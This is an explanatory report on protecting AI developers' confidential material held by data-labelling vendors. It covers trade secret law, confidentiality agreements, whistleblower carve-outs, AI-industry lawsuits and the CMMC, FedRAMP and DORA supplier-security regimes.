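| Tax Track (2007) | Some of the 600 to 700 people who received a memo | None; the memo was not even marked | Agreement unenforceable |
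| Rockwell | Engineers and vendors | Vault, marked drawings | Strong enough to go to trial |
| InteliClear | Licensees | Encrypted and compiled code | Measures reasonable |

Judges do not demand perfect security. In Rockwell, Judge Richard Posner compared the cost of further precautions with their benefit, much as a company does when deciding whether a security control is worth having. An owner who took no precautions has a weak case. Seyfarth's *Seventh Circuit Rejects Pool Technology Company's Trade Secrets Claim* (2012) reports that Fail-Safe, a pool technology company, lost because it had taken no protective measures during joint marketing talks with another company.

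### Would Larkfield's agreements hold up?

A judge would probably ask first who had signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI requires its vendors' staff to sign one or be under duties consistent with the vendor's own. If 40 of Larkfield's 4,000 doctors had no such duty, the developer could still argue that its measures were reasonable, but that would be much harder if 2,000 had none. Larkfield could avoid the problem by keeping the guide closed on its platform until a doctor accepts the terms, which would also create a dated record of each acceptance.

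The transcription company and its typists need to be under the same confidentiality duties if they hear the doctors discuss the guide. A flow-down clause helps in a trade secret case even if nobody ever enforces it against the transcription company, because it is evidence that the developer tried to protect the information at every tier.

Confidentiality duties also have to last long enough. Biedinger (2015) notes that they commonly expired three to five years after the agreement ended. In *ECT International v. Zwerlein* (1999), a Wisconsin appeals court held that a company had shown it saw no need for secrecy beyond one year when it bound an employee for only one year after he left. The safest term for a trade secret lasts as long as the information stays secret. Three years may be enough for a grading guide that the developer rewrites every few months, but not for a training method that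 it expects to use for a decade.

Finally, the judge would look at who could actually open the guide. Scale AI's publicly accessible Google Docs, some of them marked "confidential", would count against any customer whose instructions were in them. The customer could reply that the test under US law is what the owner did, and that it had bound Scale AI to secrecy. That reply would be weaker if the customer had known the links were open and done nothing. Audits and questionnaires can hurt a developer in the same way. If Larkfield admits in a questionnaire that all its doctors share one password, and the developer keeps the answer on file but does nothing about it, a rival's lawyer may later use it to show that the developer did not take secrecy seriously.

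### One vendor, three rival customers

Suppose Larkfield works for three competing AI developers, and some doctors grade answers for all three. This is realistic. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all used Mercor before its breach.

Sharing a vendor with rivals does not by itself destroy secrecy, because courts allow owners to share secrets with outsiders who understand that they must keep them confidential. But if Larkfield stores all three guides in one folder that every doctor can open, each customer will find it harder to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The data separation that OpenAI requires would help. Giving each doctor only one customer's work would help more, though it would leave Larkfield with fewer doctors for each project.

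The guides may also overlap. If all three developers independently decided to deduct points when a model fails to mention drug interactions, each may still have a trade secret, because a trade secret doesn't have to be unique to one company. But if nearly every serious competitor uses the same rule, a judge could decide that the industry generally knows it and that it therefore isn't a secret.

Suppose hackers steal all three guides. The theft alone would not end their secrecy, because a thief who keeps a file or sells it to one buyer has not made it generally known. Publication is more dangerous. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that an obscure or short-lived online posting need not destroy a secret, but it threw out an order against publishing the code in that case because the code had already spread so widely. The developers should therefore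 try to get any posted copies taken down within hours. Once the guides are common knowledge, the developers would generally have no trade secret claim against someone who starts using them, though they could still sue the thief for what he did earlier.

### What the owner can claim

A customer's best claim **against Larkfield** would probably be for breach of contract. Trade secret law is aimed at people who wrongly acquire, disclose or use a secret, and a company robbed by hackers has arguably done none of these. The contract claim would depend on what Larkfield promised. If it promised only not to disclose the guide, it can say that it kept its promise. If it promised to protect the guide with specified controls, and the hackers came in through its exempt service account, the customer has a much better case. But if all three customers won the full $2 million each that their liability caps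 allow, Larkfield would owe $6 million and have only $4 million to pay.

A trade secret claim against the thief is easy to make, because US law expressly treats electronic espionage as an improper way to get a secret. The thief has probably committed several crimes as well. But the claim is usually worthless, because the thief is likely to be anonymous, in another country and unable to pay.

**Against a competitor** that ends up with the guide, the claim depends on what the competitor did and knew:

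| What the competitor did | Likely result under US law |
|---|---|
| Bought the guide, knowing that it was stolen | Liable for acquiring it, even before using it |
| Used it without any reason to suspect a theft | Not liable for that use, but it becomes risky to continue after a warning letter |
| Hired a Larkfield doctor who secretly kept a copy at home | Probably not liable unless it encouraged the theft, or received or used the copy |
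| Wrote the same rules independently | Not liable |

Elon Musk's company xAI faced the third problem when it sued OpenAI. It alleged that two engineers took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted jobs at OpenAI, and that eight employees in all had left for OpenAI in quick succession. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She dismissed xAI's amended complaint on June 15 and did not allow another amendment, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

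xAI may have weakened its own case by acting quickly. It had obtained an order that kept one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. As Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains, this left xAI unable to argue that OpenAI had used anything Li took. Protecting the secret was still probably worth more to xAI than a stronger lawsuit.

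A competitor that uses stolen material may be hard to catch, because nobody can tell from a finished model which grading guide shaped it. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm, suggests looking for indirect signs. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car developer WeRide persuaded a judge to restrain a rival, partly because the rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed to a competitor's product that had the same odd bugs as its own.

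A developer could plant such signs deliberately. For example, it could tell Larkfield's doctors to reward answers that list side effects in an unusual but harmless order. If a rival's model began using the same order, the developer would have a reason to ask the court for the rival's internal records. The match would be weak evidence by itself, since the rival's model could have learned the order from the developer's published answers.

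### Vendors in court

Trade secret suits have become popular among AI companies, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In the clearest example between data vendors, Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025. Scale alleges that Eugene Ling, who managed its customer relationships, moved more than 100 documents, many of them about customer strategy, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor (Bloomberg Law, *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft*, 2025).

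Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha told Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) that Mercor had never opened the drive and had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale replied that this would destroy key evidence. According to Gizmodo, Scale wants damages, the return of the documents and an order against their use. As of May 2026, Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) listed coverage only of the original filing, and there appears to be no public ruling or settlement.

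After the xAI decisions, Scale will probably need to show what Mercor itself received or encouraged. The AI developers that buy from Scale are not parties to the suit, though customer strategy documents may well describe what those developers want. A developer that cares about such documents should cover them in its own contract, because the vendor may settle on terms that suit only itself.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, involves vendors less directly. Apple alleges that OpenAI used former Apple employees, job interviews and suppliers to obtain secrets about hardware (JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026)). According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, Apple says OpenAI used Apple's supplier relationships to benefit from proprietary manufacturing techniques. A supplier that has learned one customer's technique could be tempted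 to use it for another customer, just as Larkfield could reuse one developer's grading rules.

Apple brought its two contract claims only against the two former employees who had signed its confidentiality agreement, according to PPC Land. It has to rely on trade secret law against OpenAI. Apple says a login flaw let one of them, Chang Liu, still reach its network storage after leaving the company. OpenAI might argue that the flaw shows Apple protected its secrets poorly, though one flaw is unlikely to outweigh Apple's other efforts to keep its designs secret.

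OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit. On October 16 the judge approved an agreement in which the defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) says no court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret. OpenAI has since alleged that a former employee gave Apple files about an unreleased product (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

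Within about three months, Apple got access to evidence and a promise not to use its information, without having to win the case. For a developer whose guide will be out of date in a year, that may be more useful than damages later. But the developer could get the same result only against a defendant it can identify and bring to court.

### Do agreements change behaviour?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether workers who sign confidentiality agreements leak less. To run an experiment, a company would have to let one of two similar groups handle real secrets without signing, and few would agree to that. The nearest evidence suggests that signed promises affect people, though not always in ways that improve security.

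Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed more than 11,000 US workers about clauses that forbid them to join a competitor. Workers with such clauses changed jobs less, even in states where courts won't enforce them. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a clause can deter people who don't know what a court would do. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr found that workers posted more negative reviews of their employers after three states stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide unlawful conduct. This suggests that the agreements had kept some workers quiet. Neither result shows that an agreement would stop someone from selling a trade secret.

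A promise may also work by reminding people of their duty. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had about 21,500 people play a game in which they could cheat on taxes for money. Of the 21 honesty oaths tested, ten reduced cheating, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The stakes were tiny compared with those of a stolen grading guide, but the mixed results suggest that wording matters. Larkfield might do better with a short, specific statement on the screen where the guide opens than with a paragraph on page 14 of its contract.

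For somebody tempted by money, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the agreement's wording. Suppose a rival offers a doctor $20,000 for the guide, and a lawsuit would cost her $200,000. If the developer has a 5% chance of identifying her, her expected loss is only $10,000, so she gains by selling. A 20% chance raises the expected loss to $40,000, which is more than the rival is offering. Larkfield could improve its chance of identifying a seller by giving each doctor a slightly different copy, so that it could trace a leaked one.

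None of this affects outside hackers. They have signed nothing, and someone who is risking prison is unlikely to worry about a civil lawsuit. The agreement is useful only after the theft, as evidence that the developer protected its secret and as a basis for claims against the vendor.

### What an agreement cannot forbid

A Larkfield doctor notices users' names and phone numbers in conversations that the developer had promised users it would anonymise. Her agreement requires her to keep everything she sees confidential, but several laws still let her report the problem to certain recipients.

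Section 1833(b) of title 18 protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents the individual files with a court under seal, but not disclosures to a newspaper. Employers must mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice from a person's agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade secret law. Larkfield should therefore include the notice in all 4,000 agreements.

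SEC rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from hindering a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024, JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies, but the doctor could use it only if she suspected a securities violation, such as fraud on investors.

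California's SB 53 also bars the developers it covers from using contracts to stop some employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the act. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contract doctor at a vendor would almost certainly not qualify, even if she were the first to see a model give dangerous advice. Other California law protects ordinary employees who report suspected violations to the government, though it may not cover independent contractors.

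The EU directive has a broader exception. It covers people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, not only those who report to officials.

A confidentiality agreement that makes workers afraid to report problems can also make a vendor less secure. If the doctor finds that anyone with a link can open the grading guide, the developer wants to know that day, but Larkfield's managers may prefer that she tell only them. The developer can avoid this by requiring Larkfield's agreements to state that workers may report security problems directly to the developer, and by giving workers an address for those reports.

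## Government regimes for supplier security: CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA

Governments also struggle to find out about security problems at their vendors, but they have more power than an AI developer to demand this information. Three regimes use that power differently. The US Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so it would no longer have to take contractors' word for their security, though it suspended most of the outside checks in July 2026. FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that US agencies buy, lets many agencies reuse one assessment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to check their own technology vendors, and puts the most important vendors under direct supervision.

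### The three levels of CMMC

The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CMMC assigns each contract a level based on the information the contractor will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks, under the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
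| 1 | Unpublished information about a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | Controlled information for critical programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

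At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

CMMC Level 2 gives a vendor much less choice than a SOC 2 audit, for which the vendor picks its own controls. One of Level 2's 110 requirements is to identify every user, device and program that acts for a user. If Larkfield needed Level 2, its assessor would have good reason to ask for a list that included the exempt service account.

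In a CMMC Level 2 assessment, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so scores can be negative. A contractor with at least 88 points can get conditional status and win a contract while it fixes the rest. With one exception for encryption, each unfinished item must be worth only one point, which rules out a company that has not set up multi-factor login. The final contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) limits conditional status to 180 days. If an outside firm did the original assessment, an outside firm must also confirm the fixes. Level 1 has no conditional status.

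Under the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), CMMC applies to subcontractors at every tier if they handle the protected information. Each subcontractor's required level depends on the information it receives, so a contractor can spare a small subcontractor most of the compliance work by not sending it any controlled information.

A separate clause in defence contracts requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. OpenAI gives its vendors a day less, but the defence clause is stricter about evidence. Contractors must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, if the department asks, give it access for a forensic investigation.

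### Why the department stopped trusting self-assessment

The Department of Defense has required the 110 controls since 2016, but for years nobody routinely checked whether contractors had implemented them. The DoD inspector general's 2019 *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* examined nine contractors and found deficiencies at all of them, including missing multi-factor login, weak passwords and unfixed flaws.

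Nine companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and most companies would probably fail at least one of 110 requirements. Worse, the department's own contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contractors held controlled information.

In a later audit of ten universities and companies doing military research, four did not enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, MeriTalk reports. This is stronger evidence against relying on contractors' own assurances, because multi-factor login is among the best-known controls on the list.

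The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, calls self-assessment a failed method. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also reports that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It thinks IT staff have a conflict of interest, because any gap they report to their managers may look like their own poor work. Larkfield's compliance manager would be in the same position.

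The government can also sue a contractor that lies. The False Claims Act lets it recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds. The Justice Department has announced several settlements over defence contractors' cybersecurity:

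| Contractor | Year | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements |
| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Did not implement required controls or follow its plans to fix the gaps |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a false score on file |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant internal system for defence work |
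| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a false score and ran a laboratory without antivirus software |

MORSECORP's case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it the true score was −142. It did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena.

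These cases give contractors a reason to be honest and employees a reason to speak up. But five settlements in about three years is a small number when tens of thousands of companies handle controlled information. The act also applies only to someone who knows that a claim is false or recklessly ignores the possibility. An AI developer can't use it against its own vendors unless government money is involved.

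### The outside assessments that did not start

CMMC's first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessment a routine condition of Level 2 contracts. The Department of War suspended that phase on July 13, 2026. Its contracts may now require only self-assessments, according to the department's *About CMMC*, though the department still carries out some assessments itself. The 110 requirements and the 72-hour rule remain in force. The law firm Troutman (2026) told contractors to expect amendments that remove certification requirements from existing contracts.

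The War Department (2026) said the main reasons for the suspension were that costs were driving small businesses away from defence work and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline.

There were too few assessors. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. About 2,000 contractors had Level 2 certificates, out of the roughly 77,000 that the department had estimated would eventually need one. Renewing 77,000 certificates every three years means about 25,700 assessments a year. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 367 teams, and each would have to finish 70 assessments a year. With two assessors per team, as the Cyber AB proposes, each team would have to finish 47.

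Some of this would probably have eased over time, since the department planned to phase in the requirements over three years and the number of certified assessors had risen from 633 in December 2025. However, GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could waive the assessments, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

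The department estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. For a small company that needs an outside assessment, the estimate is about $105,000 over three years. That estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which the Cyber AB considers a much larger burden. A survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found an average compliance budget of $155,204 a year (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). About three-quarters of the contractors thought their budgets were at least sufficient.

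In the same survey, the average self-assessed score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier but far below the 88 required for conditional status. The share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. Merrill Research carried out the survey in May, before the suspension, so the suspension can't explain the drop in confidence. Contractors may have examined their scores more carefully because they expected an outsider to check them in November, which would suggest that the prospect of an assessment was already helping.

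Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raised a different objection to CMMC at a conference in September. She said an assessment shows only where a company stands at one moment, while security changes constantly (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is true, but the suspension removed the independent assessor without making checks more frequent, because contractors also assess themselves at Level 2 only once every three years.

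More than half of the 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favoured the pause. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. By late October a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one despite the pause.

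### FedRAMP: one assessment for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, started in 2011 to spare cloud companies the separate security reviews they could face from each US agency they sell to. The cloud company pays an accredited outside firm to test its service against a fixed list of controls, with 156 for low-risk uses, 323 for moderate-risk uses and 410 for high-risk uses. Every agency can then see the results. Each agency still decides whether to use the service, but since 2022 the law has required agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate.

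Under the traditional route, the cloud company must also submit vulnerability scan results every month and undergo a new assessment every year. It has 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw; OpenAI gives its vendors twice as long. An agency can stop using a service that falls behind on these requirements, and FedRAMP can revoke the authorisation, which would threaten the company's sales to every agency.

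The traditional route to FedRAMP authorization has often taken companies more than a year, and estimates of the cost run from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. Companies also usually needed an agency to sponsor them, and a sponsor is hard to find for a start-up with no government customers.

In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route called 20x, which does not require a sponsor. The company provides evidence that software can read instead of writing hundreds of pages about its controls, and automated checks keep testing the live service. For example, a check that everyone logs in with a phishing-resistant method could reveal Larkfield's exempt service account on the day an engineer created the exemption, which a yearly audit could not do. But the check would miss the account if the person who wrote it had thought only of human users, as Larkfield's compliance manager did.

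US agencies first got access to several AI developers' models through authorisations held by large cloud companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service received FedRAMP approval at the High level in 2024, and Google's Gemini assistant for office software received it in 2025. Agencies could also use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's and Google's government clouds. In August 2025 FedRAMP said it would prioritise AI chat services on the 20x route.

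A FedRAMP authorisation covers one service and the systems that handle federal data for it. An agency that uses Claude on Amazon's government cloud learns a lot from the authorisation about that cloud but nothing about the companies that labelled Claude's training data. FedRAMP would therefore do little to protect a grading guide, although it would be quite useful to a developer choosing a cloud host.

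Defence contractors that store controlled information with a cloud company must also make sure that company has at least a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation or meets an equivalent standard. The Cyber AB says contractors struggle with this rule. They have to decide whether their vendor counts as a cloud company, then whether its FedRAMP listing is valid. If it has no listing, they must examine a large body of evidence. The Cyber AB suggests accepting ISO 27001 certificates or well-scoped SOC 2 reports in some cases.

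### DORA: the customer checks, and regulators watch the largest vendors

DORA has applied since January 17, 2025 to about 20 kinds of EU financial company, including banks, insurers and investment firms. These companies remain responsible for the work of their technology vendors, and their regulators check how well they manage those vendors. DORA does not require the vendors to be certified.

Under DORA, each financial company must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to its regulator. The register records what each vendor does, whether the service supports a critical or important function, how easily the company could replace the vendor, and which subcontractors the service depends on. Regulators can combine the registers to find vendors that many financial companies share. AI developers have nothing similar, so a developer can't easily tell how many of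 its rivals would also be disrupted if one labelling platform or cloud host failed.

Article 30 of DORA lists terms that every technology contract must contain. They include where the vendor will store data, how the customer gets its data back if the vendor becomes insolvent, and when the customer may terminate. The vendor must also help with an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts that support a critical or important function need more:

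- unrestricted rights for the customer and its regulator to inspect and audit the vendor
- precise performance targets, and notice of anything that could seriously affect the service
- security measures and tested plans for emergencies
- a transition period during which the vendor keeps working while the customer moves elsewhere

Few of the AI developers' published terms include anything like the transition period, which makes a customer's threat to leave more credible.

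Under DORA, financial companies must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as such, and no more than 24 hours after they become aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month after that. The financial company must report even if the incident happened at a vendor. A bank with a 24-hour deadline can't easily accept a contract that gives its vendor 48 hours to report an incident, so the rule puts pressure on vendors without applying to them directly.

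European regulators also supervise some vendors themselves. In November 2025 they published their first list of critical providers, which has 19 companies:

- **cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
- **consulting and outsourcing:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **networks and data centres:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Equinix and InterXion (part of Digital Realty)
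- **financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk

Anthropic and OpenAI are not on it, though both rely on companies that are.

A lead regulator can demand documents from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion a year in sales, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. The recommendations are not binding, but if a vendor ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of its services.

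DORA's rules on subcontractors are less ambitious. For critical functions, the contract must specify which parts of the work the vendor may subcontract, and the customer must have a chance to object to material changes. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a draft article on how banks should monitor the whole subcontracting chain, because it exceeded the regulators' mandate under DORA. Banks must still assess the risks of long chains, but they have fewer detailed instructions for doing so.

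### How the regimes compare

| | CMMC | FedRAMP | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contractors' systems that hold protected defence information | Cloud services used by US agencies | Technology services used by EU financial companies |
| Who checks | The contractor for now, with some government assessments | An accredited firm that the vendor pays | The customer, with regulators supervising critical providers |
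| Penalty | No contract; lawsuits over false claims | Loss of authorisation | Fines and orders, mostly against the financial company |
| Cost | About $105,000 over three years for a small company's outside assessment, plus the controls | Several hundred thousand dollars or more on the traditional route | No certificate to buy, but customers and vendors must manage the contracts and audits |
| Subcontractors | Same rules at every tier that handles the information | Services that handle federal data are part of the assessment | Contract terms, notice of changes and entries in the register |

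Outside assessors for CMMC and FedRAMP have the same conflict of interest as SOC 2 auditors, because the vendor pays them. The main protection is that the government decides what they must test and can remove their accreditation. CMMC assessment firms must also pass an assessment by Defense Department staff. This is stricter than SOC 2's peer review every three years, but it limits how quickly new firms can start.

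### Would they work for AI developers' vendors?

The best argument for copying these regimes is that they would replace many partial checks with a single good one. Suppose a dozen customers each spend $10,000 a year examining Larkfield, and Larkfield spends another $10,000 answering each of them, for a total of $240,000 a year. An outside assessment at CMMC's estimated price would cost about $35,000 a year and could be much more thorough. Customers would still want to ask about their own projects, but they could stop asking about general security practices such as passwords.

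A fixed list would also make it harder for vendors to exclude an awkward system. If the rules required an assessment of every system that holds customers' confidential data, Larkfield could not offer a report that covered only its payroll software.

However, the cost per employee is much higher for small companies. An outside assessment costs Larkfield, which has 40 employees, about $870 per employee a year. A company with 4,000 employees would pay about $10 per employee. The Cyber AB replies that around 80% of CMMC's assessment firms are small businesses that have met the same 110 requirements. This shows that small companies can meet them, but these firms sell security assessments, so they had the expertise and a strong reason to pass.

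Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on what the vendor holds. Suppose Larkfield would have to spend $190,000 a year, with $35,000 for assessments and $155,000 for compliance, the average defence contractor's budget. A breach would cost Larkfield and the developer $53 million in total, so together they would break even if the spending cut the yearly chance of a breach by 0.36 percentage points. Larkfield itself would lose only $5 million, so for it to break even alone, the spending would have to cut the chance by 3.8 points, which is nearly all of its 4% risk. A developer that wants this level of assurance from a small vendor should therefore expect to pay for most of it. The spending would almost never make sense for a vendor that labels public photographs, where a breach might cost $500,000.

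Start-ups also change their systems faster than these regimes were designed for. The Cyber AB says that a contractor that significantly changes a certified system must pay for another complete assessment, which discourages it from improving the system. Even if few of the weekly changes to Larkfield's platform counted as significant, the company might delay a useful security improvement until its certificate was due for renewal. The Cyber AB wants assessors to be allowed to check only what has changed. FedRAMP's automated checks would be a better model for a company like Larkfield.

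Fixed lists of controls also go out of date. NIST published a new version of the standard behind CMMC's Level 2 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one. An official list of controls for AI vendors might easily be two years behind current attacks.

A regime also needs a clear definition of what it protects, which the Defense Department has had trouble with for years. According to Harper, companies complained that officials mark controlled information inconsistently, which leaves contractors unsure which systems the rules apply to. An AI developer would have to decide whether a grading guide, a list of orders or a half-finished training environment counts as protected, and then label it. If it labelled everything as protected, every vendor would fall into the most expensive tier.

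Small vendors can avoid much of the cost if they never hold the data. The Cyber AB suggests that the government or large contractors could provide a secure environment for small companies to work in. CMMC's rules already favour this arrangement, because a home computer that only displays a remote desktop, and can't store or copy the protected information, is outside the assessment. Larkfield's doctors could work this way on the developer's platform, which would remove the need to assess 4,000 homes.

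AI developers may find the Defense Department's power as a buyer the hardest part to copy. The department can refuse to give a company any contracts, and a company that makes missile parts has few other customers. AI developers compete for the same scarce specialist vendors, so if only one developer required certificates, it might lose its best vendors to a rival. Developers could agree on a common standard, but competitors who jointly refuse to deal with certain vendors risk breaking antitrust law. To limit that risk, they would need to make the standard open, base it on security and let each developer decide whether to require it. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same rule on all developers, as the EU did with banks.

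### Proposals that reach AI developers and their vendors

The US has taken a first step towards such a rule. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. It is meant for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, which could include several of the largest AI developers. The framework must cover theft of AI systems, insider threats, tampering, and supply chain risks such as poisoned training data. The strictest measures are for the systems that matter most to national security.

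CMMC hardly addresses the risk of poisoned data, because it is mainly about keeping information secret. A labelling vendor could guard a developer's files perfectly and still let a dishonest worker insert harmful examples. If the department takes this part of section 1513 seriously, developers will probably have to ask their labelling vendors how they check the work as well as how they protect it.

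Congress wanted the department to build on existing programmes, including CMMC, and to report on its progress by June 16, 2026. The department does not appear to have published the AI framework or a contract clause based on it. Less than a month after the June deadline, it suspended CMMC's second phase, so the framework would now have to build on a programme under review. The framework could still set requirements, but without outside assessors the department would mostly rely on AI developers' descriptions of themselves and their vendors.

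*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, proposed a different kind of scale, with five security levels defined by the attackers each should resist. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop most criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND treats supply-chain attacks as one of the main routes to a model's weights. A cloud host that stores the weights would therefore need to withstand the same attackers as the developer, because a thief would choose the easier target. The levels are much less helpful for a vendor like Larkfield, which never receives weights.

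RAND's levels are recommendations, and no accredited body certifies that a company has reached one. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, comes closer to a working scheme. It divides responsibility for 243 control objectives among cloud hosts, model developers, application makers and customers. This would help a developer and its host find a control that each had left to the other. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company can begin with a self-assessment, as the Defense Department's contractors did.

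## How AI developers apply these controls to fast-growing vendor networks

AI developers have no official scheme to rely on, so they have to check vendors themselves. Some vendors change too fast for a yearly check. The best-documented example is Mercor, an expert-labelling platform that started in 2023. The table shows its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12), using figures from The Next Web and Outlook Business's *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

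| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million |
| September 2025 | $500 million |
| Early 2026 | $1 billion |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |

That is twentyfold growth in 15 months, or about elevenfold a year. A developer that reviewed Mercor once a year would have found a very different company each time.

Mercor keeps much less than $2 billion, because its contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay. In July it had about 400 full-time staff and paid contractors more than $4 million a day. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network has more than five million experts. Spread across that network, $4 million a day is 80 cents per person, so most of them can't be doing regular paid work. Mercor may still hold their applications and recorded interviews, so a breach could affect far more people than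 it employs.

Spending on simulated training environments has also grown quickly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Many of the companies selling to AI developers are young. Deeptune, which makes these environments, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications when Mercor bought it in July 2026. Fireworks, the model host that had two breaches in October, was founded in 2022, according to Greig.

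No large AI developer seems to publish a full count of its vendors. OpenAI's list of 19 companies leaves out vendors that handle only training data.

### Why speed strains the checks

Contracts for training environments often last one quarter, or 13 weeks. A six-week security review of a new vendor would take up almost half of that time. A SOC 2 Type 2 report usually covers at least three months, so a new vendor could finish the contract before its auditor had enough evidence to write one. The research team that wants the data will probably ask for an exception, and the security team will find it hard to refuse if a rival developer is already training on similar data.

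A developer also has less bargaining power when few companies can supply the experts it needs. Mercor does depend heavily on AI developers. Companies that build foundation models supplied about 91% of its $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Together they could demand almost any security measure, but they compete with each other, and one that insisted on a slow inspection might wait longer for its data. Their influence may also decline, since Mercor expects their share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030.

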